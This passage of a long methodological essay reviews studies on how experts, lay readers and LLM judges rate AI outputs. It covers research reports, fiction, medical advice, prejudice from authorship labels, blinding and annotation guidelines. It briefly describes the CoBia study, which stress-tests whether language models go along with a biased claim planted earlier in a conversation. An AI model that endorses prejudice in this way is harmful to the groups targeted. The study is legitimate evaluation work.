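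Some of the disagreement arose because the reports were about equally good. When the researchers kept only the pairs that compared the best-ranked system with the worst, agreement rose to 73.1%.

In a later round, the annotators also marked irrelevant passages in each report, rated whether it covered what they expected, and checked whether its citations supported its claims. The researchers then compared these ratings with the medals each annotator gave. An annotator they call FancyFox mostly preferred reports he or she had rated relevant and complete. WoolyCat put substantially more weight on whether citations supported the claims, along with relevance.

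Nobody asked the annotators how they weighed the criteria, so the weights were unstated, but FancyFox might have been able to name them. Nor are the weights personal standards in the strict sense, since the task invited each annotator's own preference. They are also uncertain, because each annotator judged at most ten questions in this round, and the questions differed between annotators. FancyFox may have had questions on which the reports differed mainly in relevance. Hwang and colleagues plausibly conclude that experts hold different notions of quality, but the evidence would be stronger if all five annotators had read the same reports.

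### Near-experts, deep experts and LLM judges

This round had two settings. In the first, the near-expert setting, four annotators picked five existing questions each, giving priority to those they considered within their own expertise. (Some of them may therefore have been domain experts on some of the questions.) In the second, all five annotators wrote five questions each on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. Hwang and colleagues call this the deep-expert setting. The researchers compared both sets of judgments with those of an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The shares of pairs on which the judge and the annotators agreed were:

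| Judgment | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Claims that citations fully support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The language-model judge's ratings were closer to the near-experts' overall but closer to the deep experts' on relevance. Hwang and colleagues infer that language models can stand in for a general researcher but not yet for someone who knows the exact topic.

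The first setting had only 60 pairs and the second 75, so differences of 8 or 11 points could easily be chance. On relevance, the rank correlation between the judge and the annotators didn't rise (0.26 for near-experts and 0.23 for deep experts). In the second setting, the researchers also replaced one system, Elicit, whose reports the judge had consistently rated higher than the annotators did. That change should have raised agreement, which may partly explain the rise on relevance but makes the fall in overall agreement a little more surprising.

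In a follow-up, the annotators reviewed 151 passages where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the matter subjective. In both settings, they kept their own verdict only 15–17% of the time. The near-experts switched more often, while the deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004) if one treats the 151 decisions as independent, but they aren't quite independent because a handful of people made them all.

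The near-experts may have deferred because the judge's explanation taught them something, or because they felt unsure and the explanation sounded confident. Nobody checked whether the judge was right, so the deep experts may have held firm out of either knowledge or stubbornness.

Hwang and colleagues recommend near-experts for validating LLM judges meant to simulate ordinary users, and deep experts where the criterion requires their knowledge. But if a developer chooses near-experts because they agree with the judge, he can no longer use their agreement to assess whether the judge is any good.

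In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), dietitians, clinical psychologists and lay people chose the better of two answers to 25 requests in each field. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as the judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, but with lay people 80% of the time in both fields. Dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and psychologists 72%, more than either group agreed with GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with both groups of experts by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with lay people by the same amount.

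GPT-4 is long out of date. The percentages also seem to count the 25 requests, and if so, the lay people's lead is four or five requests in each field. The researchers suggest that developers trained GPT-4 mostly on lay people's preferences, which would explain the pattern. In that case, its agreement with lay annotators doesn't confirm that they are right, because it learned from people like them.

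The experts' reasons are at least as informative as the percentages. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts often preferred the shorter answer. One psychologist explained that a reader asking about symptoms might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that too much information could cause needless worry. Most lay people wouldn't think of that, and someone who saw only the scores could mistake it for a taste for brevity. An unstated standard can therefore reflect professional knowledge, which a client would lose by telling the psychologists to ignore length.

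### Grading answers to one's own question

In Hwang and colleagues' comparison, the deep experts had more expertise than the near-experts and had also written the questions, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Anyone who writes a question, expert or not, knows what she meant to ask, which helps her judge relevance. She may also already have an answer in mind and mark down reports that take a different approach.

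The graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) were even closer to the problem. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each of the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference. They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

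These graders had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which approaches were promising and what others had already published. Their own paper also answered the question differently. The reviews are public, so readers can examine each objection.

Viet Nguyen reviewed the paper that got a 1, which was about how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate after deployment. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. His objection is sound even if his own paper relies on such a signal, which would have given him a motive to reject the conclusion. He also readily confirmed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work.

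He also recognized that the agent's proposed test closely resembled two published methods. He asked why the agent had written its own version of D3M, a detection method from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), when the original code was public. Beating its own version of a rival method proves little if that version is bad. An outsider could check all of this in an afternoon but might not know where to look.

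The other review, by David Africa, contains a clearer sign of attachment. The agent had to find out whether one can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a comment he said he wouldn't put in a real review. That point included searching the space of traits automatically and using it to train future personalities. The agent's instructions mentioned neither, because the researchers had deliberately avoided hinting at promising paths. By this standard, the agent could only have succeeded by guessing what the original authors found interesting.

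Africa evidently saw that this was a personal standard, since he kept it separate from his formal objections, but it may have influenced them anyway. His first formal objection was that the method had no practical benefit. The task partly implied this criterion, since the instructions called for a test on some behavior that the agent hadn't directly trained. But reviewers have to judge how much benefit is enough, and someone who has just written a paper with a particular use in mind may expect more.

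His other complaints don't depend on his own paper. He objected that the agent had picked its traits by hand, and that it trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words. AI reviewers that saw only the finished paper and a review form raised many of the same faults, including the hand-picked traits, and they had no rival paper to defend. Their agreement counts for less because they never accepted any draft, and a reviewer that objects to everything will also find the real faults. They were also milder than the authors, mostly giving a "weak reject". The authors may have scored more harshly because they were attached to their own work or because they better understood how serious the faults were.

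The rejections were probably correct, since both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to exclude them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The graders were also coauthors of the study, and some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. These possible biases would matter much more if the agent's papers had been nearly good enough to accept.

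Strangers would grade without the original authors' attachment to their work, but also without much of their knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A better control would be a second team that had worked separately on the same question. Its members could grade the agent's paper and the original without knowing who wrote which. If they found the same faults in the agent's paper as the original authors did, it would be hard to attribute those criticisms to attachment.

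## Literary taste and attitudes towards AI

Readers can't check whether one paragraph of fiction is better written than another in the way they can check a factual objection, such as one reviewer's complaint that an AI agent measured a personality trait by counting words. When trained writers and lay readers disagree about the quality of fiction, neither group is plainly wrong, and readers may have only their personal standards to judge by. Writers also have a stake in the result, because they may lose work to the models they are rating.

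### Trained writers and general readers

The best comparison of experts and lay people is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs to imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since replaced by newer models, received the same material as a prompt. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, leaving out the passages it would have to imitate.

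Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt with the same content, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they thought was better written. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The 28 writers were the expert readers, and 516 college graduates hired online were the general readers. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair.

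The researchers report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds in its favor are p/(1 − p), and the odds in favor of the human excerpt are (1 − p)/p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a higher ratio favors the AI. Because of the square, the ratio looks more extreme than the choices behind it. The experts' ratio for prompted models was 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing. But the square root of 0.13 is 0.36, so the experts chose about 2.8 human excerpts for every AI excerpt. The table gives the results for writing quality, with the shares worked out from the ratios:

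| Readers and models | Odds ratio | AI excerpt chosen (approx.) | Agreement within the group (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Experts, fine-tuned models | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

With prompted models, experts and general readers had opposite preferences. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, and general readers did so by a wider margin. The change was even larger for style, where the odds ratio rose from 0.16 to 8.16 for experts and from 1.06 to 16.65 for general readers.

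The experts only mildly preferred the fine-tuned models' writing quality, and the true share could plausibly be from 52% to 63%. This result also rests on only 30 AI excerpts, one per author, each compared with three human excerpts.

The general readers barely agreed with one another. Some may have been guessing, although the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison and required everyone to explain their choices. Differences in taste would also produce a low kappa, and the researchers had expected this.

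*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up, counts majority votes instead of single judgments. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of the pairs with prompted models, and AI writing in 62% of the pairs with fine-tuned ones. This isn't an independent replication, because the 28 experts, the numbers of pairs and the experts' kappas all match the earlier study. The expert judgments are therefore probably the same too, and only the panel of 131 lay readers differs. The paper is more useful for its analysis of readers' reasons and its interviews with 21 of the writers.

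### Discernment or prejudice

The experts may have disliked the prompted models' excerpts because the writing was bad, or because they could tell that an AI had written them.

The reasons they gave suggest the former. Two experts who compared the same imitations of Annie Ernaux both complained that one excerpt explained too much, and one found this condescending. The experts' explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for lay readers, and more often cited particular lines. Lay readers tended to praise a text for flowing well or being easy to follow. One found the sentences unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. That objection is a mistake if the question was which excerpt sounded more like Wallace, but a matter of taste if it was which was better written.

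The experts also changed their preference when the models' style changed, although they didn't know the source of the excerpts in either round. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the excerpts from the prompted models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of AI quirks such as clichés.

However, a reader prejudiced against AI would have changed her verdicts too, because she can only mark down AI writing that she recognizes. Fine-tuning removed the clues that a text was AI-written along with its faults. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence of discernment than it first appears.

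The experts' agreement after fine-tuning is better evidence. They often picked the same excerpt (kappa = 0.67) even though fine-tuning had probably left little to identify the AI by, so they must have been responding to similar things in the text. Their shared taste may still be a school's taste. One of the writers told the interviewer that these programs push students to write in a "very specific and sort of odd way", and another compared the programs' homogenizing effect to AI's.

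Some evidence that the experts were prejudiced against AI writing comes from Pangram, an AI-text detector. The higher an excerpt's Pangram score, the less likely the experts were to choose it. When they judged style, the odds of choosing an excerpt were 6.3 times as high at the lowest score as at the highest. General readers' choices varied much less with the score.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables is explained by a third. The density of clichés explained 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. Adding two other stylistic features raised this to 25.4%. The remaining three quarters could come from a dislike of anything that sounds like AI, or from faults that nobody measured, such as the over-explaining that the experts complained about.

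The link between the experts' dislike of an excerpt and its Pangram score also adds little to the finding that they preferred the human excerpts. Pangram flagged nearly all of the prompted models' excerpts and none of the human ones, so its score mainly separated the two groups.

The experts had a personal reason to prefer human writing. They had written the human texts, and although none judged their own, they were comparing their peers' work with a machine's. Several told the interviewer that AI threatened writers' livelihoods. One said "you want to always be picking the person" and was more disappointed when she had chosen the AI's text herself than when others had. But these interviews took place weeks after the judging, once the writers had learned which texts were the AI's. The interviews are good evidence of a motive but don't show that it affected anyone's choices.

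Neither paper reports that the experts guessed the source of each excerpt, which would have helped to settle the question. If experts who didn't recognize a prompted model's excerpt as AI writing disliked it as much as those who did, prejudice could hardly be the reason. Researchers could also test whether experts rate human writing full of the same clichés any higher.

### How readers weigh the qualities of a story

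Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to describe each reader's taste numerically. They combined five public datasets in which 101 readers had judged 1,471 short texts by people and AI systems, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, readability and range of topics. They start from the idea that a reader's verdict is a weighted sum:

U_j(i) = w_j1 · x_i1 + w_j2 · x_i2 + … + w_j17 · x_i17

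Here x_if is the amount of feature f in story i, and w_jf is the weight that reader j gives it. Suppose one story scores 4 for readability and 1 for rhetorical variety, while another scores 2 and 3. A reader with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives the stories 3.1 and 2.3, and prefers the first. A reader with the opposite weights gives them 1.9 and 2.7, and prefers the second, though neither reader has misread the stories.

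This also gives a more definite meaning to p_ij, the term for a rater's particular standards. Apart from a constant that belongs to her severity, it is the sum of

(w_jf − average weight of f) · x_if

over all the features. A reader with unusual weights will therefore depart from the average in a predictable direction whenever a story has a lot of the features she cares about.

To estimate the weights, Marco and colleagues took every pair of stories that a reader had scored differently, calculated how their features differed, and trained a separate model for each reader to predict which story she had preferred. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, because these predicted better than a simpler model. A feature's weight was how much it helped the trees distinguish preferred stories from rejected ones. The weight doesn't show whether a reader liked or disliked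 the feature, so a reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them could get the same number. The researchers inferred the direction of each group's preferences from the stories it had liked.

Marco and colleagues then sorted the readers into two clusters by their weights, without using information about their expertise. The cluster they call surface-focused consisted mostly of lay readers, and its members' verdicts depended on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The cluster they call holistic consisted mostly of experts, and its members' verdicts depended more on the range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and the story's emotional course.

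However, the experts and the lay readers read different stories. In one dataset, business students compared film synopses by ordinary people with synopses by a small language model, and preferred the AI's 57.59% of the time. In another, critics and writers compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, and preferred the AI's 2.16% of the time. Business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories. The weights also depend on the stories, since a feature that hardly varies within a dataset can't help predict anyone's choices. The clusters may therefore partly reflect differences between the datasets rather than between the readers.

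A third group, ten literature students, all rated stories from a single collection but were split between the two clusters, which is some evidence against this explanation. Experts and general readers also differed in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, where both groups read the same pairs. So there are probably two kinds of taste, but the clusters can't show how much they differ.

### Whose taste to measure

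A company that wants to know which model's stories the public will enjoy should ask the public. If it asks trained writers instead, a dislike they all share is a bias, b in the earlier formula, and hiring more writers won't reduce it. But a literary magazine that wants to know whether a model can judge submissions as its editors do needs to measure that dislike too.

Even for the first purpose, an average can be misleading. General readers chose the prompted models' excerpts about 57% of the time, and Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. Both are narrow majorities among people who may want very different things. Comparing short excerpts also favors writing that is pleasant at first sight. One of the trained writers worried afterwards that they had looked mainly for readability and had chosen the easier text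 over the more unusual one.

Experts can sometimes set their own taste aside when asked. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 20 physicians compared radiologists' reports with AI-simplified versions. In 200 evaluations, they preferred the radiologist's report 148 times but judged the AI's version better suited to patients 162 times. If every evaluation answered both questions, the physicians gave both of these answers in at least 110 evaluations. The simplified reports would have looked like a failure if the physicians had been asked only which report they preferred.

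The physicians may still have been wrong about patients. As described earlier, oncologists and cancer patients came to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4 or a doctor sounded more empathetic. Asking experts to judge for an audience is a substitute for asking the audience, and some experts know their audience better than others.

### The same text under two labels

Researchers can separate attitudes to AI from opinions about a text by keeping the text the same and changing only its stated source. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant looked at eight chest X-rays, each with findings and a suggested diagnosis. This advice was deliberately wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had prepared all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI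 system called CHEST-AI and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They said that both sources performed on par with experts.

On a seven-point scale, the radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher when they thought it was Dr. Johnson's. For the other physicians, the difference was 0.22 points, which could be due to chance. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the physicians with more expertise in the task were averse to AI advice. But the gap between 0.53 and 0.22 could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the radiologists were more averse to it than the other physicians.

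The rating averaged four questions, two of which asked how much the physician trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. A physician with a low opinion of AI could reasonably give low scores on those two. The label also had no clear effect on how often the physicians reached the correct diagnosis, so the radiologists seem to have relied on the AI's advice about as much as on Dr. Johnson's, despite their ratings. That is reassuring for patients, but less so for anyone hiring annotators, because they need the ratings themselves.

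The radiologists' aversion disappeared in a later experiment by much the same team. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reused the X-ray task but gave only correct advice. Radiologists rated advice with the AI label 0.02 points higher and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Radiologists were also 0.32 points more confident in their own diagnoses when they thought an AI had advised them. Perhaps attitudes had changed, or perhaps people judge an AI more harshly after seeing it make mistakes. The first result may also have been partly due to chance.

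Professional self-interest could explain the radiologists' aversion in the first experiment, since an AI that reads X-rays competes with them. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how strongly each physician identified with the profession and for their attitude to AI, but this doesn't rule out self-interest. The labels were randomly assigned, so both groups held similar attitudes from the start, and controlling for those attitudes could change the result little. A better test is whether the people with the strongest attitudes respond most to the label.

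*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested how authorship labels affect readers' ratings of fiction. Each of 254 people read one of two very short stories, which was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or left unlabeled. On average, the label made no reliable difference to ratings of creativity, originality or enjoyment, or to willingness to recommend the story. But people with a more positive attitude to AI gave higher recommendation ratings to stories labeled as AI-written, while their attitude made no such difference for stories labeled as human-written. An average effect near zero can therefore hide individual biases that cancel out, and these wouldn't cancel out on a panel of novelists who mostly dislike AI.

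Other experiments have found that labels do shift the average. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), 556 people compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in 99 styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They chose the version they thought fitted the style better. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

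The researchers call the difference between the last two figures, 13.7 percentage points, attribution bias. Some of it may be respect for Queneau, because the human label included his name. The researchers also tried neutral labels, but only on language models. The models had shown an even larger bias than people, 34.3 points, and neutral labels didn't remove it. Using an LLM judge therefore doesn't avoid prejudice against AI unless the source is also hidden from the judge.

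In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated the advice labeled as human slightly more empathetic and reliable than the other two (by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation). The label didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand. This suggests that attitudes to AI most affect ratings on criteria that readers can't settle from the text.

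These experiments show that lay readers can be prejudiced against AI, but none of them used professional writers as readers, so they don't show whether writers would rate a passage lower just because it was labelled as AI-written.

### What blinding removes

Hiding the source removes the effect of the label, but it leaves the rater's taste untouched and doesn't stop her from guessing. How much prejudice survives depends on how well she guesses. Suppose she takes off d points whenever she believes an AI wrote a text. She believes this of a share h of the AI texts and, mistakenly, of a share f of the human ones. On average, the AI texts lose hd points and the human texts lose fd, so the comparison shifts by

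hd − fd = (h − f) · d

When labels are honest, h is 1 and f is 0, so the AI loses the full d points. Perfect blinding makes h and f equal, so the prejudice lowers both sides' scores by the same amount.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals rated messages to patients, half of them written by GPT-3.5. The professionals correctly identified 73% of the GPT messages but also attributed 50% of the human messages to GPT. The difference, h − f, is 0.23, so a prejudice of half a point would have shifted the comparison by only about 0.12 points. The share of AI texts that raters recognize doesn't show on its own whether blinding failed, because a rater who attributes every text to AI will recognize all the AI texts.

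Blinding failed when Krichevsky and colleagues compared ChatGPT 3.5 with physicians. Three evaluators saw both answers to each of 70 medication questions, unlabeled and in random order. One evaluator identified the AI's answer 69 times and the other two did so all 70 times, which puts h − f at 0.97 or more. They preferred the physicians' answers in 97–100% of cases. The evaluators had also co-written the paper, and they may have known that chatbots tend to write longer answers than doctors. The median answer length in this study was 186 words for ChatGPT and 77 for the physicians.

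The physicians' answers may well have been better. ChatGPT had described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, which a rater could object to without being prejudiced against AI. But the ratings can't show how much of the preference came from such errors and how much from knowing the source.

Researchers could make the sources harder to recognize by giving all the answers the same length and layout. But this could hide a real difference in quality, since physicians may be better at being brief. Researchers also can't remove everything an experienced reader might notice without rewriting the text. An easier precaution is to ask raters, after they finish scoring, which texts they think an AI wrote. Their guesses allow readers to estimate h and f, though they don't correct the ratings.

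Hiding AI authorship from annotators matters less when AI wrote all the texts. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), 17 specialists in life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact, reviewed answers from eleven models. They knew that AI had written every answer but not which model had written which. A general dislike of AI would therefore lead them to grade all the models more harshly without favoring any of them. It could still distort absolute results, such as the finding that 37% of answers contained inaccurate or misleading information. The accuracy scale may have made such distortion more likely, because its top grade was "expert / better than human", which some specialists may be reluctant to give to any machine.

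The comparison was uneven even though the models' names were hidden. Answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared with its reasoning attached, and nothing marked where the reasoning ended and the answer began. This confused the specialists, and the model received the lowest score for quality of explanation. Donaldson and colleagues attribute the low score to the display rather than the model.

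## Written guidelines that limit personal opinion

Written guidelines can tell an annotator which standards to apply, though they don't change her taste. Whether a client should set those standards depends on what the ratings are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a descriptive approach, in which annotators give their own views, from a prescriptive one, in which every annotator applies the view in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive guidelines, while a social media company training a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

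The complaint that experts put their opinions into their ratings is valid only under the prescriptive approach. For example, a lawyer who marks an answer down over a disputed doctrine does nothing wrong unless the client who commissioned the ratings said to treat the doctrine as good law.

Many clients never say whether they want annotators to follow written guidelines or give their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues classified 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse. Two fitted neither approach, including one whose creators listed 11 detailed criteria, among them the use of a "problematic" hashtag. Four were descriptive, but none of their creators had said outright that they wanted annotators' own opinions. The datasets were hand-picked and contain text written by people, so these proportions mean little for model outputs.

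The same mixture does occur there, though. In *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model built by Thomson Reuters, 35 attorney editors rated pairs of answers without knowing which system had written which. They were asked whether each answer was legally sound, and also "Would you find the response useful? Or would you use this response?" Usefulness may depend on which attorney is answering, though soundness shouldn't. An attorney may also find an answer useful without being willing to use it. On legal queries, the model scored 5.7 to 9.1 points out of 100 above each of five competitors for usefulness, but ranged from 1.2 points behind to 2.4 points ahead for soundness. A client could consider this a clear win or a near tie, depending on which question he cares about.

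### An experiment with three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues also tested how much guidelines can change labels. They randomly divided 60 crowd workers into three groups of 20, and every worker labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group reported whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another received a short definition, under which hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. The remaining group received detailed criteria. The table gives the average agreement within each group, with a version of kappa for more than two raters:

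| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.72% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help, but the detailed criteria helped a great deal. Workers given the detailed criteria didn't just label everything the same way. They used the rarer of the two labels about 17% of the time, compared with about 20% in the other groups, as calculated from the published figures.

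The researchers had chosen only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so there was more disagreement than usual for the criteria to remove. The annotators were all crowd workers. Experts might find it easier to apply a rule they dislike, since judges and doctors often have to, or they might find it harder because they know the arguments against it.

### What guidelines can specify

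The simplest way to keep opinions out is to define the criterion. For *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators with doctorates in tax law checked the legal issues that a language model had extracted from court judgments. They first agreed that an issue was "a legal question explicitly decided by the judge in the reasoning section", and that it had to involve interpreting or applying a source of law. Under this definition, an annotator can't mark the model down for omitting a question just because they find it interesting. The annotators didn't also rate the issues without the definition, so its effect is unknown.

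Definitions can help when they remove a specific ambiguity, as they did for the students who coded chatbots' replies to delusional users. But a definition may just move the disagreement to another word, such as "abusive". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about instructions for LLM judges, where terms like "objectivity" and "appropriate coverage" mean different things to people from different political and theoretical traditions.

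Guidelines can also settle borderline cases in advance. The two tax lawyers read ten judgments and the model's output together to find cases that their definition didn't settle, such as issues that partly overlap and judgments that deal only with costs. The best evidence that such detail changes labels comes from the Twitter experiment, where labels made with the short definition differed from those made with the detailed criteria, though the experiment can't show which details mattered. The evidence for experts is weaker. The six clinicians who judged how chatbots handled suicide risk agreed well using a form that settled one disputed case for them, but nobody rated the same conversations with a vaguer form.

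Detailed guidelines are also long, so annotators need time to learn and consult them. The guidelines that Google (2024) gives to the people who rate its search results fill about 170 pages.

Guidelines can also tell annotators to set their preferences aside. Search Engine Land (2019), a trade publication, reported that Google had added an instruction to its raters that their ratings "should not be based on personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs ...".

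Telling annotators to set aside their personal opinions seems to have a limited effect. The crowd workers who labeled biased news sentences for MBIC had a similar instruction, yet they agreed poorly, and more with people who shared their politics. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but didn't eliminate it. In their own experiment, the prompt for the group with detailed criteria also told workers to disregard their feelings, while the published prompt for the short-definition group didn't. That instruction may have contributed to the first group's gain, but the MBIC result suggests that most of the gain came from the criteria.

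None of this evidence covers experts, who may find the instruction particularly hard to follow. An annotator can set aside a preference only if she recognizes it as one, and a lawyer who dislikes bullet points may believe they are bad legal writing.

Telling annotators whom to judge for may work better. In the same 2019 revision, Google changed a heading that told raters to represent "the User" so that it referred to people in their own locale. There is some evidence from experts for this approach. Naming patients as the audience reversed the physicians' overall verdict on AI-simplified radiology reports, though the physicians may have misjudged what suits patients.

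Finally, guidelines can require a reason for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline each label is based on, because that information is otherwise lost. If the lawyer who dislikes bullet points had to name the rule behind her deduction, she would find none. She might then drop the deduction or record it under "completeness", where a reviewer could notice that it didn't belong.

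Annotators can also mark the passage they are reacting to. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) suggests labeling passages within sentences. Its annotators labeled evaluative language sentence by sentence, and the researchers struggled to assess the labels because they didn't know what the annotators had focused on.

Requiring annotators to give reasons probably reveals their personal standards more than it stops them from applying those standards. The general readers who compared passages of fiction had to explain every choice and still barely agreed, although their instructions let them follow their own taste. Experts can also invent a principled reason after the fact, as the three psychiatrists may have done in their interviews, though a quotation or a rule is harder to invent.

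### Showing annotators the biased view

To test whether language models would go along with prejudice, *CoBia* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner, 2025) made up conversations in which the model had already made a biased claim about a social group, then asked it a follow-up question. Four graduate students judged 300 model outputs each.

Annotators normally have to decide which claims about, say, a nationality are prejudiced, and people with different politics will disagree. Nikeghbal and colleagues showed the students the biased claim beside the model's output to reduce the influence of the students' own beliefs. The students then mostly had to decide whether the output supported the claim.

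Two of the students judged whether the output was biased, using instructions that also covered derogatory remarks in general. The other two judged only how the output related to the claim, such as whether it agreed with or rejected it. The two pairs had almost identical kappas (0.54 and 0.55), although the narrower question might be expected to leave less room for opinion. With only two students in each pair, this is weak evidence about whether a narrower question increases agreement.

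The study can't show whether displaying the claim helped, because all four students saw it. They had also attended detailed training sessions, and the researchers hadn't recruited them as experts on prejudice. In *LimitBias!*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju compare crowd workers' opinions on a topic with their labels, which suggests a way to measure the effect. If displaying the claim works, annotators' labels should be less closely linked to their opinions when they can see it.

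Such guidelines also narrow the question. Some outputs in the study contained offensive language but didn't support the claim, and an LLM judge given the narrower instructions often classed them as unbiased. That label is correct if the client wants to know about one stereotype, but a client who wants to catch every insult would miss some.

### Flaws in published guidelines

Many researchers don't release their guidelines, or release flawed ones. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, collected 3,233 papers published from 2020 to 2022 at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on language processing. Of the 677 papers that involved human evaluation, only 202 (29.84%) released their guidelines. These papers contained 227 guidelines, and 77.09% had at least one flaw.

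Ruan and colleagues sorted the flaws into eight types: ethical problems, wording that favors certain results, ambiguous definitions, unclear ratings, neglected edge cases, assumed prior knowledge, overly rigid instructions and other flaws. Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most common. One guideline told annotators to use "your subjective judgement" to choose the better of two image captions but also required the caption to be descriptive or figurative, so an annotator who preferred a plain caption couldn't know whether her preference counted.

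The figure of 77% depends on a strict standard. Four college students identified the flaws, and the researchers made them redo batches with low accuracy, which would have pushed the students towards the researchers' own view. One guideline counted as having unclear ratings even though it specified how many points to deduct for errors such as a wrong pronoun. Assumed prior knowledge also counted as a flaw, but a guideline for cardiologists can safely assume some cardiology. Most importantly, Ruan and colleagues counted flaws without measuring how much those flaws changed the ratings.

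The list is still useful for checking a draft. Chen and colleagues recommend having a language model write the guideline, revising it by hand to fix any of the eight flaws, and then having a model search for any that remain. This takes little expert time, though they report no comparison with guidelines written in other ways. They still recommend a calibration session afterwards, in which annotators rate the same examples and discuss their differences.

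### One medical answer under two guidelines

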